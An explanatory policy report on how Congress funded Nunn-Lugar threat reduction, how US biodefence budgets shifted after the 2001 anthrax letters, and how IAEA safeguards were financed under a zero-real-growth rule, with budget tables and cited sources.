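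Using a transfer let senators vote for the programme without voting against unemployment benefits or naming a defence project to cut. The treaty act also barred any spending until the White House budget director had confirmed that it counted under the defence ceiling, so the programme could not use up room set aside for domestic spending. By contrast, Congress labelled the $100 million for the airlift as emergency spending.

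### The price of the transfer

The Pentagon still had to find the $400 million, about 0.14% of the defence bill. The law barred it from taking money from training, major equipment repairs or anything else the defence secretary considered essential to the forces' readiness. Officials had to find the money in what remained, so each dismantling project took funds from another office and gave that office a reason to delay.

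Spending did begin slowly. *Russian Nuclear Weapons*, July 1992 testimony by Congress's auditors at GAO, found no shortage of funds but said officials had yet to tie most of the $400 million to specific projects. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* attributes the delay mostly to the time needed to reach agreement, both among American departments on a common policy and with each of the four countries that had inherited nuclear weapons (Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan). The United States needed a legal agreement with each country before it could spend anything there, and mistrust and Russian secrecy slowed those negotiations. Spending from a direct appropriation would therefore probably have started slowly too.

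The transfer did make delay more dangerous for the programme, because the permission covered only one year's defence budget and Congress had to extend it. For 1993, one law raised the ceiling to $800 million over two years, and the U.S. Congress' *FY93 Department of Defense Appropriations Act* (1992) allowed a second transfer of up to $400 million. Legislators also began to direct small parts of the money. One of these two laws capped spending on studies of Soviet nuclear waste disposal at $10 million and the other required at least $10 million, so the Pentagon had no discretion over the amount.

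Transfers funded the programme through the recession and an election year. The U.S. Congress's *FY94 Department of Defense Appropriations Act* (1993) then ended the reliance on them by giving the programme $400 million directly, as its own line in the defence budget. The U.S. Code shows that Congress also let the Pentagon keep using the two earlier permissions during 1994.

### Twenty-one years of budgets

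The Congressional Research Service lists what Congress authorised for the Pentagon's programme each fiscal year, in millions of dollars:

| Year | $m | Year | $m | Year | $m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 400.0 | 1999 | 440.4 | 2006 | 415.5 |
| 1993 | 400.0 | 2000 | 475.5 | 2007 | 372.3 |
| 1994 | 400.0 | 2001 | 443.4 | 2008 | 428.1 |
| 1995 | 400.0 | 2002 | 403.0 | 2009 | 434.1 |
| 1996 | 300.0 | 2003 | 416.7 | 2010 | 424.1 |
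| 1997 | 364.9 | 2004 | 450.8 | 2011 | 522.5 |
| 1998 | 382.2 | 2005 | 409.2 | 2012 | 508.2 |

The total is about $8.8 billion, or an average of $419 million a year. Actual spending in a given year could be lower, as it was in 1992. If prices rose by 2.5% a year, the 2012 figure was worth about 22% less than the original $400 million.

The Pentagon's figures also leave out work that moved to other departments. In 1996 the Energy Department took over the protection of nuclear materials, with $70 million, and the State Department took over a $33 million centre in Moscow that gave grants to weapons scientists. The drop in the Pentagon's budget that year was therefore partly a transfer and partly a real cut. The Clinton administration had requested $371 million, the House Armed Services Committee, under a new Republican majority, offered $200 million, and the two chambers settled on $300 million.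 By 2012 the three departments together had about $1 billion a year for the former Soviet states.

The other changes were mostly small. George W. Bush's first budget, written before the September 2001 attacks, cut the programme by almost 10%. His administration requested only $348 million for 2008 because a large project was nearly complete, and Congress added $80 million.

### Results that supporters could count

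The programme could show its results more easily than prevention usually can, because destroyed missiles can be photographed and counted. Lugar's office published a running tally, which by 2013 showed more than 7,600 strategic warheads deactivated, about 900 intercontinental missiles destroyed and 33 missile submarines dismantled. The Pentagon also said it helped Russia move between 1,000 and 1,500 warheads securely each year, and it counted 45 trainloads in 2008.

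Supporters could cite these numbers when asked what America had bought. When President Obama awarded Lugar a medal in 2013, he cited "thousands of missiles and bombers and submarines and warheads" that no longer threatened the country. But the National Security Archive (2013), a research group that collects declassified documents, describes the programme as an underappreciated success that remained largely unknown outside expert circles. If the scorecard protected the budget, it did so by persuading legislators rather than by creating public demand.

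A warhead counted as "deactivated" had come off its missile or aircraft, but Russia could still keep it in storage. American money mostly paid to destroy the missiles, submarines and other systems that delivered warheads. Russia had agreed to eliminate many of these under START, an arms reduction treaty, so it might have destroyed some of them without help, though probably later. The scorecard could not measure how many, or how many thefts the new locks and guards had prevented, even though theft was the danger the senators had stressed most in 1991.

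Budget increases often went to work whose results were harder to count than destroyed missiles. Between 2002 and 2004, annual funding for destroying Russian strategic weapons fell from $133 million to $58 million, while funding for biological security rose from $17 million to $54 million. The large increase in 2011 also went mainly to biological security and a new nuclear security initiative. By then, the programme's visible successes may have made legislators more willing to trust it with less visible work.

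### Rearmament, diversion and weak controls

The longest-lasting objection was that American money would free Russian money for new weapons. Whether it did depends on what Russia would have spent otherwise. Suppose dismantling a set of old submarines costs $30 million and the United States pays $20 million of it. If Russia would have paid the full $30 million, it now has $20 million to spend on new missiles. If it would have paid only $10 million and left most of the submarines to rust, the American money frees nothing. Russia was close to the second case in the early 1990s, when its economy was extremely weak and security at its weapons sites was deteriorating. The objection became stronger as Russia's finances recovered in the 2000s.

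The 1991 law tried to deal with this in advance. Before a country could receive help, the president had to certify that it was committed to six things:

- investing substantially in the dismantling itself
- giving up military modernisation beyond its legitimate needs, and not replacing the destroyed weapons
- keeping material from old warheads out of new ones
- helping the United States to verify the destruction
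- complying with arms control agreements
- respecting human rights

The president certified a commitment, which is much easier to establish than compliance. Congress later debated how freely presidents should be able to waive such conditions.

Other rules were meant to keep money from being diverted. The president had to notify Congress 15 days before committing any funds and report every quarter on how the government had spent them. The law also favoured American technology and technicians, which kept some of the money out of foreign officials' hands and gave American companies a stake in the programme. It encouraged recipients to repay the United States in oil or minerals. Later laws, according to headings in the U.S. Code's *Cooperative Threat Reduction with States of Former Soviet Union* (2010), required on-site managers and withheld some funds until certain permits were in place.

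Congress also narrowed what the programme could fund. The 1994 authorisation had allowed it to pay for housing discharged Soviet officers and cleaning up former military sites. Both uses could be defended, for example because officers with nowhere to live might resist the closure of their bases, but they looked like foreign aid. The Republican Congress elected in November 1994 banned both.

Poor access to Russian sites was harder to fix by law. The Pentagon bought 123 kilometres of fencing for warhead storage sites. Russia's defence ministry insisted on installing it but reportedly made little progress. American staff could not enter the sites to fit better alarms until the two countries reached new agreements in 2003. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the programme a Pentagon bureaucracy that had done "relatively little" and had not fulfilled its central purpose of destroying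 nuclear weapons. This criticism was fair for some projects but understated the programme's work on missiles and submarines.

The sponsors usually replied that the spending served American security. Nunn said in the 1991 debate that he did not consider it aid. Paul Sarbanes, a Maryland Democrat, argued that leaving the weapons intact might cost the defence budget far more than $500 million. William Perry, defence secretary under Clinton, later called the programme "defense by other means".

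### Why the funding lasted

The cost being a small share of the defence budget can't by itself explain why senators changed their votes. The package that failed on 13 November was about 0.34% of the defence bill and the one that passed on 25 November was about 0.17%, so neither would have made much difference to the armed forces. The small sum did make the transfer practical, since the Pentagon could find $400 million without cancelling a major weapon.

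Nunn-Lugar's place in the defence budget probably mattered more. In 1992 Congress also considered the Freedom Support Act, a broader aid package for the same countries. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that lawmakers were wary of new foreign aid in an election year when voters were worried about the economy. The act passed, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Former Soviet Union and U.S. Foreign Assistance in 1992* (2004) records 20 votes against it in the Senate and 164 in the House, compared with 8 Senate votes against the Nunn-Lugar amendment. The two measures differed in size and content, so the defence label can't explain the whole gap in votes.

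The sponsors had the clearest influence at the beginning. Nunn revived the plan within two weeks of a humiliating defeat, and Lugar gave Republicans a reason not to treat it as a Democratic project. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2017) says the work could not have happened without the two senators' leadership. The Center is an advocacy group with reason to celebrate them, but the events of November 1991 support the claim. Having a senior sponsor in each party also helped when control of Congress changed. In 1996 the Senate, by then under Republican control, approved Clinton's full request, while the House tried to cut it almost in half.

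The two senators' influence can't fully explain the programme's later funding, because Nunn left the Senate at the start of 1997 and Congress kept the budget near $400 million or above for most of the next fifteen years. Supporters changed their justification for the programme as new threats emerged. In 1991 they presented it as an emergency response to the Soviet collapse, by the middle of the decade as a way to keep weapons from hostile states, and after September 2001 as a defence against terrorism. Each new threat gave legislators a current reason to fund an organisation that already had staff, contracts and a record of results. Those results came too late to explain why Congress created the programme, but they seem to have helped it survive.

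The House tried to cut funding for a plant to destroy chemical weapons at Shchuch'ye, in Russia, for 1998 and 1999, and the Senate restored it both times. For 2000 the House succeeded in stopping construction money, but Congress still authorised the full $475.5 million for the programme and directed it to improve security at chemical weapons stores instead. By 2004 the plant was being funded again, with $200 million, almost 45% of the programme's budget that year. Because the programme had several projects and purposes, opponents could block one project without reducing total funding.

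Russia, not Congress, ended the work in Russia. The Russian government announced in 2012 that it would not renew the agreement on the same terms, partly to show that it no longer depended on foreign aid. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015) reports that the agreement expired in June 2013 and that Russia stopped several Energy Department projects late in 2014. American spending on threat reduction worldwide fell from about $1.65 billion in 2013 to $1.25 billion in 2015.

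## American biodefence after the 2001 anthrax attacks

Congress funded threat reduction in the former Soviet Union at a fairly steady level for two decades, but its spending on biodefence (work to prevent biological attacks or limit their harm) nearly quadrupled in a single year. Weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill.

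The United States already had a small biodefence programme before the 2001 attacks. According to *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19*, President Clinton pushed for a stockpile of medicines and better planning in 1998, reportedly after reading a novel about bioterrorism. After the anthrax letters, Congress passed the Bioterrorism Act of 2002 by nearly unanimous votes. Biodefence spending still rose, even though the economy was in recession for most of 2001 and the federal surplus was disappearing.

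### Spending before and after the letters

The US government publishes no total for biodefence spending. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018) explains that each agency requests its own money, and several congressional subcommittees then decide on the requests separately. Researchers outside government have therefore compiled the totals, using different definitions of biodefence.

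*Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2007) counts civilian and military programmes together. The figures below leave out Project BioShield, a separate fund for buying medicines.

| $ billion | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 1.3 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
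| In 2002 prices | 1.3 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 |

Most of the first year's increase went to the health department, whose biodefence funding rose from $324 million to almost $3 billion. The overall increase looks even steeper in early counts that covered only civilian programmes, which put 2001 spending at about $414 million.

*Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) gives a later series for civilian programmes. The next table compares this series, again without BioShield, with Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) funding for state and local preparedness, most of which goes to health departments as grants. The CDC funding was $940 million in 2002, according to Trust for America's Health's *Ready or Not* (2019).

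| Fiscal year | Civilian biodefence, $bn | In 2002 prices | State and local preparedness, $m | In 2002 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | – | – | 940 | 940 |
| 2006 | 5.84 | 5.3 | 823 | 740 |
| 2007 | 5.49 | 4.8 | 767 | 670 |
| 2008 | 5.46 | 4.7 | 746 | 640 |
| 2009 | 6.00 | 5.1 | 747 | 640 |
| 2010 | 5.65 | 4.8 | 761 | 640 |
| 2011 | 5.73 | 4.7 | 664 | 550 |
| 2012 | 5.56 | 4.5 | 657 | 530 |
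| 2013 (estimate) | 5.86 | 4.7 | 666 | 530 |

The conversions are approximate and use the price index for the whole US economy. Trust for America's Health's *The Impact of Chronic Underfunding of America’s Public Health System* (2019) uses the same index and finds that the CDC's entire budget fell 10% in real terms between 2010 and 2019.

Civilian biodefence spending was about the same in cash terms in 2013 as in 2006, but about 11% lower in real terms. The state grants fell much further, losing 28% of their real value over those seven years and more than 40% from 2002 to 2013. By the time of the 2019 report, they had recovered only to $675 million in cash terms.

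Some increases in Sell and Watson's series are misleading. Their 2009 total, including BioShield, is $8.2 billion, but $2.2 billion of that was the second instalment of money Congress had set aside in 2003, not a response to the 2009 influenza pandemic. Part of the 2013 rise came from the Pentagon moving ten existing National Guard response forces into a programme that the series counts.

### Why drug makers wanted a guaranteed buyer

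Drug companies had little commercial reason to develop a treatment for anthrax. Hardly anyone catches anthrax in a normal year, so the US government was likely to be the only large customer, and companies couldn't know whether a future Congress would pay.

Suppose a vaccine costs 200 to develop and has a one-in-four chance of working. To break even on average, the company must earn 800 from a success. If it also thinks there is only a 50% chance that the government will still want to buy the vaccine, it must earn 1,600, so a credible promise to buy halves the price it has to charge.

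President George W. Bush proposed Project BioShield in 2003 to make such a promise possible. It worked in four steps:

1. Congress appropriated $5.593 billion in advance for use over ten years. It made $3.4 billion available for 2004 to 2008, and the rest, with anything left over, for 2009 to 2013.
2. The Department of Homeland Security determined which biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear agents posed a material threat to national security.
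3. The health secretary, with White House approval, could sign a contract to buy a set amount of a medicine up to eight years before its expected delivery. Congress later extended this to ten years.
4. The company developed the medicine at its own risk, and the government paid only when the company delivered a substantial part of the order.

Congress provided the $5.593 billion in the autumn of 2003, before passing the programme's founding law, the Project BioShield Act, in July 2004. Congress usually passes a programme's founding law before funding it.

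In the first contract, in November 2004, the health department agreed to pay the company VaxGen $879 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen missed a deadline, and the department cancelled the contract in December 2006. Gottron (2011) reports in *Project BioShield* that the company kept only about $1.5 million, for security upgrades, and the other $877 million became available for other purchases. Because payment was due on delivery, the government lost little money, but it still had no new vaccine.

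Many in Congress concluded that the guarantee was not enough to get companies through the expensive years between basic research and a finished product. In 2006 Congress allowed the health department to pay up to half of a contract's value as a company met agreed milestones. It also created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) to fund late-stage development directly.

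Paying for development shifts part of the risk to the government. In the example, if the government covers half of the development cost whether or not the vaccine succeeds, the company needs only 400 from a success. The government still spends 200 on average (100 plus a quarter of 400, instead of a quarter of 800), but it now loses 100 each time a vaccine fails. Critics objected to these losses and argued that companies were better than officials at choosing which products to develop.

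### Where the $5.6 billion went

Congress had set the money aside for ten years but could still take it back. The Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* shows that Congress cancelled or moved $2.3 billion, about 41% of the fund. The smallest purchase figure below is what remains after subtracting the others.

| Use | $ million |
|---|---|
| Anthrax vaccine and treatments | 1,454 |
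| Smallpox vaccine and antiviral | 1,085 |
| Botulism antitoxin | 476 |
| Medicines for radiation and nerve agents | about 294 |
| Moved to BARDA, mainly to develop new medicines | 1,825 |
| Moved to basic research | 304 |
| Moved to pandemic influenza | 137 |
| Cancelled | 25 |

Industry representatives reportedly complained that these transfers made it harder for companies to raise money from investors. The fund was meant to keep payment from depending on future appropriators, but the transfers made it partly depend on them.

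However, Gottron points out that the health department was spending about $300 million a year instead of the $560 million Congress had expected. Without transfers or cancellations, it would have had to commit $1.16 billion a year from 2011 to 2013 to use up the fund before it expired. Few medicines were ready to buy, so paying to develop more was a reasonable use of the money. Four-fifths of what Congress removed went to BARDA for this purpose. The transfers for influenza and basic research, some of which also helped biodefence, came to 8% of the original fund.

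Congress also refused some requests. In 2009 House and Senate negotiators rejected President Obama's request to buy influenza medicines with the BioShield money. They were more willing to use the fund to develop anthrax and smallpox medicines than to let it become a general reserve for epidemics.

### Yearly money after 2013

When the ten years ended, Congress authorised up to $2.8 billion for 2014 to 2018, which kept the average at $560 million a year. But this time it appropriated money one year at a time, and the first appropriation was only $255 million. BARDA began to receive its own development money instead of drawing on the fund.

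A company signing a long contract could no longer be sure that the government had already set aside the money for its final deliveries. But the new money did not expire, so the health department could save part of one year's appropriation for a later purchase.

Yearly funding mainly left companies less certain about future budgets, and did not lead to a lasting fall in the amounts provided. Congress provided $255 million again for 2015, $510 million for each of the next two years and $710 million for 2018. The five-year total was about $2.2 billion, or 80% of the authorised maximum. From 2016 onwards, the yearly amounts were well above the average of $330 million a year that the health department had committed from the advance fund.

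### Emergency money from influenza to COVID-19

Sell and Watson exclude money meant only for pandemic influenza, so their series misses some of the largest increases. Congress provided most of the money for major outbreaks through supplemental appropriations:

| Emergency | First major request | Congress approved | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 2009 | $1.5bn | $7.7bn | About 8 weeks |
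| Ebola, 2014 | $6.2bn | $5.4bn | About 6 weeks |
| Zika, 2016 | $1.9bn | $1.1bn | About 7 months |
| COVID-19, first law, 2020 | $2.5bn | $8.3bn | Under 2 weeks |
| COVID-19, further money, 2022 | $22.5bn | Nothing | – |

Congress approved more for influenza than a year of ordinary civilian biodefence spending, but made $5.8 billion of it conditional on a further request from the president. This pattern fits the evidence that voters reward relief more readily than preparedness.

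Emergency money is less useful when it arrives late. While Congress argued about emergency funding for Zika, a virus that can cause severe birth defects, the administration took about $44 million from the state preparedness grants to pay for the early response. This left health departments with less money for general preparedness. Watson, Nuzzo and colleagues (2017) argue in *Strengthening US Public Health Preparedness and Response Operations* that Ebola and Zika showed the need for continued investment in these departments.

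The table's largest single drop in grants, from $761 million to $664 million, came in fiscal year 2011, too early for the budget caps to have caused it. Congress passed that year's final spending law in April, four months before the Budget Control Act created the caps. Pressure to reduce the deficit was already strong, since Republicans had won the House in November 2010 by promising cuts. The caps may have helped to keep the grants nearly flat in cash terms afterwards, while inflation reduced their value.

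The same April 2011 law moved $415 million from BioShield to BARDA. Legislators could support drug development with money that an earlier Congress had provided, but state health departments had no such reserve.

The COVID-19 pandemic then led to far more funding than any earlier outbreak. Operation Warp Speed, the government's vaccine programme, spent more than $10 billion and applied BioShield's main idea on a much larger scale, by agreeing to buy hundreds of millions of doses before regulators had approved any vaccine. BARDA staff already knew how to write such contracts, a benefit of the earlier spending beyond the stockpiled anthrax vaccine.

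By 2022 Congress was no longer willing to borrow. In March the Biden administration asked for $22.5 billion for Covid-19 vaccines, treatments and tests. Republicans said earlier money remained unspent and wanted savings elsewhere to cover the cost. Party leaders agreed on $15.6 billion, funded partly by taking back aid promised to states, but removed it from a spending bill when governors and House Democrats objected. A $10 billion agreement in the Senate then stalled in a dispute over border restrictions. The administration had to take money from testing and protective equipment to buy vaccines for the autumn.

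The Biden administration had also proposed $88 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress did not provide it. Legislators knew the danger, since more than a million Americans had died of COVID-19 by then, but they demanded savings to offset the money. The proposal then had to compete with other programmes when most people no longer felt they were in an emergency.

Congress increased the ordinary state grants from $675 million in 2020 to $735 million in 2023, but prices rose faster, so the grants lost about 6% of their real value.

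### Which programmes lost money

Total funding for civilian biodefence rose after the 2001 anthrax letters and stayed many times higher than before them. Public health experts often describe this history as a cycle of "panic and neglect", in which governments spend heavily during a crisis and lose interest afterwards. That description fits the supplemental appropriations well but the total poorly.

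Broader figures also suggest that actual cuts were smaller than warnings implied. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, estimated that federal spending on all health security, including nuclear and chemical threats, would fall by almost $800 million in 2017. For 2018 the administration proposed a cut of $1.25 billion, more than double the total actual decrease in all years since 2010, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Proposed FY2019 federal budget cuts health security funding by 4%* (2018). Congress then rejected many of the proposed cuts. It often restores money in this way, so presidents' requests are a poor measure of neglect.

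The individual programmes changed much more than the total:

| $ million | 2006 | 2013 (estimate) | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late-stage development of medicines (BARDA and its predecessor) | 54 | 415 | +580% |
| Military research on biological defence | 307 | 681 | +96% |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 474 | 549 | +2% |
| Biodefence research at the National Institutes of Health | 1,604 | 1,319 | −27% |
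| State and local preparedness | 823 | 666 | −28% |
| Hospital preparedness grants | 474 | 377 | −30% |

Money for developing and storing medicines grew or held its value, while money for health departments and hospitals fell. *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States* (Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli, 2020) reports that the hospital programme's budget declined consistently from 2003 to 2018, though Sell and Watson's figures show a brief rise in 2010. A programme that helped 127 local areas plan for attacks lost all its funding in 2011, according to *Healthcare Preparedness*.

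One plausible reason is that companies make the medicines under large contracts, and a cancelled contract is easy to notice. A health department's grant can shrink by 3% a year without forcing anything to close. The department leaves a post empty or trains its staff less often, and nobody outside sees the difference until an outbreak.

Funding for the preparedness grants fell even though they reach every state, as NIST's manufacturing advice centres do, so geography doesn't explain the pattern. The grants have no equivalent of the centres' business clients, and few residents know that a federal grant pays for their county's emergency planner.

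Programmes with more than one purpose seem to have kept their funding better. Sell and Watson separate programmes that deal only with deliberate biological attacks from those that also help with natural disease or other disasters. Leaving out BioShield, funding for the first group fell from $671 million in 2006 to $517 million in 2013, while funding for the second rose slightly in cash terms, from $5.17 billion to $5.34 billion. Part of the difference arose because agencies merged some specialised programmes into broader ones. Serving many purposes also wasn't enough to save the state and hospital grants.

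### Equipment, staff and expiry dates

Some of the decline may have been sensible, because the first grants paid for things that health departments needed to buy only once. *Giants on Clay Feet* describes a brief surge of spending after 2001 in which many of the country's roughly 2,000 public health laboratories bought new equipment and computer networks.

But the same laboratories hired staff and arranged round-the-clock cover, and those costs recur every year. North Carolina set up seven regional teams in December 2001 to support local health departments, according to *Changes in public health preparedness services provided to local health departments*. Salaries make up most of the cost of such a team, so cutting its grant soon leads to fewer staff.

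In 2002 prices, grants fell from $940 million to about $530 million by 2013. The end of one-off purchases could explain the whole decline only if those purchases had made up roughly 44% of the original money. If they had made up a quarter, continuing the remaining work at the same scale would have taken about $885 million in 2013 prices, but grants that year totalled $666 million.

The timing also counts against this explanation. State and local preparedness received $3.78 billion from 2001 to 2005, nearly all of it after the attacks, so yearly funding stayed above $900 million for about four years. If new equipment had been the main cost, funding should have fallen sooner. The sharp drop in 2011 came almost a decade after the first grants, when most of that equipment would have been due for replacement.

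A stockpile has recurring costs because vaccines and drugs expire. The Congressional Research Service lists the long-term cost of maintaining the stockpile among the issues facing Congress. Every successful BioShield purchase adds to this cost, and if the total budget doesn't grow, replacing old doses leaves less money for new medicines. Britain's new biosecurity laboratory could face a similar problem once it has spent its start-up grant.

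### Decisions in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the federal health department tried to cancel about $11 billion in grants left over from the COVID-19 pandemic, much of it for state and local health departments. Some of these departments had used the money to employ laboratory and vaccination staff, and they began layoffs within days. A federal court blocked the cancellations in the states that sued. The grants were temporary, so the departments would have lost these staff eventually unless their states paid for them.

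That August the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., ended almost $500 million worth of BARDA projects, 22 in all, to develop mRNA vaccines, which manufacturers can adapt quickly to a new virus. His department had cancelled its support for Moderna's mRNA vaccine against bird flu in May. Kennedy argued that mRNA vaccines don't protect well enough against respiratory infections, but many vaccine researchers rejected this.

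Fiscal pressure doesn't explain these decisions, because the department had also committed $500 million that May to an older method that uses whole inactivated viruses. A ten-year fund like BioShield wouldn't have prevented them either. Federal contracts normally let the government cancel for its own convenience, so money set aside in advance can't protect a project from a secretary who rejects the technology.

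For fiscal year 2026 the administration proposed ending both the state preparedness grants and the hospital programme. It said states could do the CDC's preparedness work more effectively themselves. Congress kept both programmes in the health spending law it passed early in 2026. They began fiscal year 2027 under the stopgap funding that runs until 11 December, so health departments don't yet know how much money they will have for the rest of the year.

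## International nuclear inspectors on a flat budget

Funding for international nuclear inspections hardly rose for decades while the work multiplied, unlike American biodefence spending, which jumped after an attack. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out these inspections, known as safeguards. Its staff measure nuclear material, take samples and review camera footage to check that governments aren't diverting uranium or plutonium to weapons. The same budget must also cover setting safety standards and helping poorer countries use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and energy.

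### How members set and share the budget

The agency's secretariat drafts the budget, a 35-member Board of Governors negotiates it, and the full membership adopts it each September. A member's share depends mainly on the size of its economy, not on how many of its sites the inspectors visit. Nuclear companies pay nothing directly. In *What Price Nuclear Governance?* (2016), Trevor Findlay, a former Australian diplomat, puts the American share at just over 25%.

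Since 1971 poorer countries have had a discount on safeguards costs, because they objected to paying for inspections of an industry that mostly belonged to rich countries. The richest members cover the difference. By 2015 China was the largest beneficiary, saving nearly €1.8 million that year. The discount is due to end by 2030.

From the mid-1980s the main contributors imposed zero real growth, a rule that a budget may rise only with inflation, even if the workload grows. *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* (Carlson and Tilemann, 2026) traces the rule to the Geneva Group, an alliance of mostly Western governments that coordinates its positions on United Nations budgets. Those budgets had grown quickly as more countries joined, and the group wanted to contain costs and force UN organisations to become more efficient. It applied the rule to nearly all of them,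 regardless of what they did.

Fiscal pressure only partly explains the agency's flat budget. Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the agency from 1997 to 2009, complained in a speech published by the IAEA that members had insisted on zero growth "in good times, when you had plenty of money, and in bad times". Tight domestic budgets did sometimes make contributors stricter. In 2013, when automatic spending cuts were in force in Washington, the United States at first refused even an increase for inflation, and dropped its objection only in July. Its initial position amounted to zero nominal growth, a stricter rule that freezes a budget in cash terms. Britain's 2025 settlement did the same to the budget of its AI Security Institute.

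### Work that grew faster than the money

The US National Nuclear Security Administration estimated that the number of facilities under safeguards more than tripled in 25 years. Findlay combines this estimate with the agency's own records:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Facilities under safeguards | More than tripled in 25 years |
| Highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium under safeguards | Six times as much after 25 years |
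| Agreements giving inspectors wider powers | None in 1996, 127 by 2015 |
| Inspectors | About 250, steady for several years to 2015 |
| Regular budget, after inflation | Flat in most years from 1985 |

A tripling of facilities in 25 years means growth of about 4.5% a year. If the budget stays level in real terms over the same period, the money per facility falls by two-thirds. The safeguards budget rose by about 22% in real terms between 2003 and 2007, but even with that increase, the fall would be about 60%. These figures are only a rough guide, because a small research reactor takes much less work to inspect than a plant that separates plutonium.

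Carlson and Tilemann mention about 800 inspectors in 2026, which would suggest that the inspectorate had tripled. But their figure probably covers the agency's whole safeguards staff, including analysts and technicians.

Individual countries can also increase the workload suddenly. Inspections in Iran cost €3.1 million in 2009 and €12.5 million in 2014, more than in any other country except Japan. The 2015 agreement to limit Iran's nuclear programme then added an estimated €9.2 million a year.

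### Donations, borrowed experts and fewer visits

The agency made up part of the gap with voluntary contributions. For 2016 it had a regular budget of €359 million and expected another €50 million in donations, not counting its aid programme. Governments also lent experts whose salaries they paid, and supplied equipment and technical studies. The agency leaves this in-kind help out of its budget figures, so the published totals understate how much it depends on donors.

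Inspectors also replaced some visits with cameras and remote sensors that monitored stored material, and with analysis of satellite images and published information. Under a system called integrated safeguards, a country that had accepted the wider inspection powers and shown no sign of hidden activity received fewer routine inspections.

The agency had expected this system to save a lot of money, but its external auditor found that the agency could not demonstrate the savings "in hard figures". A 2010 study for the US Department of Energy concluded that the extra analysts and training would probably cost more than the agency saved on inspections. The agency also needed €7 million for 2016 and 2017 to keep replacing between 200 and 250 old cameras, and had no funding for it.

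### What donors can influence

Donors often earmark money for particular activities, so the agency may have funds for a project that one government likes but none for a task its members have ranked higher. After the attacks of September 2001, most of the money for protecting nuclear material from terrorists came from donations. The regular budget for 2004 included only $1.3 million for the nuclear security programme. Members had agreed that this work mattered, but they left the agency to raise money for it every year.

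Uncertain funding also made it harder to hire experts. The agency could offer only one-year contracts with donated money, and many experts would not leave a secure job and move to Vienna for that. Donors rarely paid for the staff who raised and administered the contributions, so the agency had to spend more of its regular budget on those staff.

Safeguards would suffer considerably if their largest donor, the United States, withdrew its funding. In 2013 it provided about €36 million through the regular budget and another €22 million voluntarily, together about a third of all safeguards funding. Ending only the voluntary part would have cut that funding by roughly an eighth. Carlson and Tilemann warn that such dependence can give donors too much influence over an organisation that has to be neutral.

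In the summer of 2015, inspections in Iran depended on donations that were due to run out at the end of September. Findlay expected the governments that supported the Iran agreement to donate more, so an immediate collapse was unlikely. He was more worried that they would lose interest after some quiet years and leave the agency to pay for the inspections out of a flat budget.

### The 2003 increase

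Supporters of a larger budget could point to two failures of the older inspection system. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at sites they had been visiting. North Korea then restricted inspectors' access in a dispute over how much plutonium it had produced. In 1997 the agency's members agreed the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

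The new powers came without matching funds. *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a 1998 report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that two groups of members limited what the agency could spend on stronger safeguards. The major contributors insisted on zero real growth, and developing countries wanted spending on inspections to stay in balance with technical aid. GAO also found that the agency had no long-term plan showing the total cost of the new measures, which probably made it harder to persuade either group.

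ElBaradei told the board the same year that "not much additional saving is possible", according to the Acronym Institute. The budget stayed flat for another five years. In 2002, the IAEA proposed a 2003 budget with zero real growth but warned of a "pressing need" for more money from 2004.

By the time the board considered that request, North Korea had expelled the inspectors and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. Iran's construction of a uranium enrichment plant had become public, and the United States had invaded Iraq after a dispute over weapons inspections. The secretariat had asked for more money before most of this happened, so the crises probably did more to persuade members than to create the need. The request also had the support of President George W. Bush's administration, which could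 have been its most powerful opponent.

The board agreed the increase in July 2003. The IAEA's *Report to the Board of Governors by the Co-Chairmen* (2003) gives the planned figures, here in millions of dollars at 2003 prices:

| | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear verification | 89.3 | 100.4 | 103.7 | 106.9 | 108.7 | +22% |
| Everything else | 155.7 | 159.6 | 160.6 | 161.2 | 161.4 | +4% |
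| Total | 245.0 | 260.0 | 264.3 | 268.1 | 270.1 | +10% |

Verification, which is almost entirely safeguards, received 77% of the new money. The secretariat had asked for $108.5 million for verification in 2004, but the agreement delayed that amount until 2007. The Arms Control Association puts the whole regular budget for 2007 at about $370 million, which makes the increase look much larger. Most of the difference comes from inflation and the rise of the euro, since the agency pays most of its costs in euros.

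Developing countries had little reason to support an increase that went mainly to inspections, so the negotiators offered them several things in return:

- The discount on safeguards costs would begin to shrink in 2006 for better-off recipients and in 2008 for the rest, instead of in 2004.
- From 2005, negotiations on the target for technical aid would take account of inflation and of changes in the regular budget.
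- The agency suspended a charge on countries that received aid projects.
- Members in arrears could take ten years to pay, instead of five.

These concessions cost the rich members something, but moving aid into the regular budget, which developing countries had long wanted, would have cost them more. The charge soon returned in another form, according to the IAEA's *Annual Report 2004*. Findlay gives the new rate as 5% of a project's cost. One member state still had reservations about parts of the package, but the published report does not name it.

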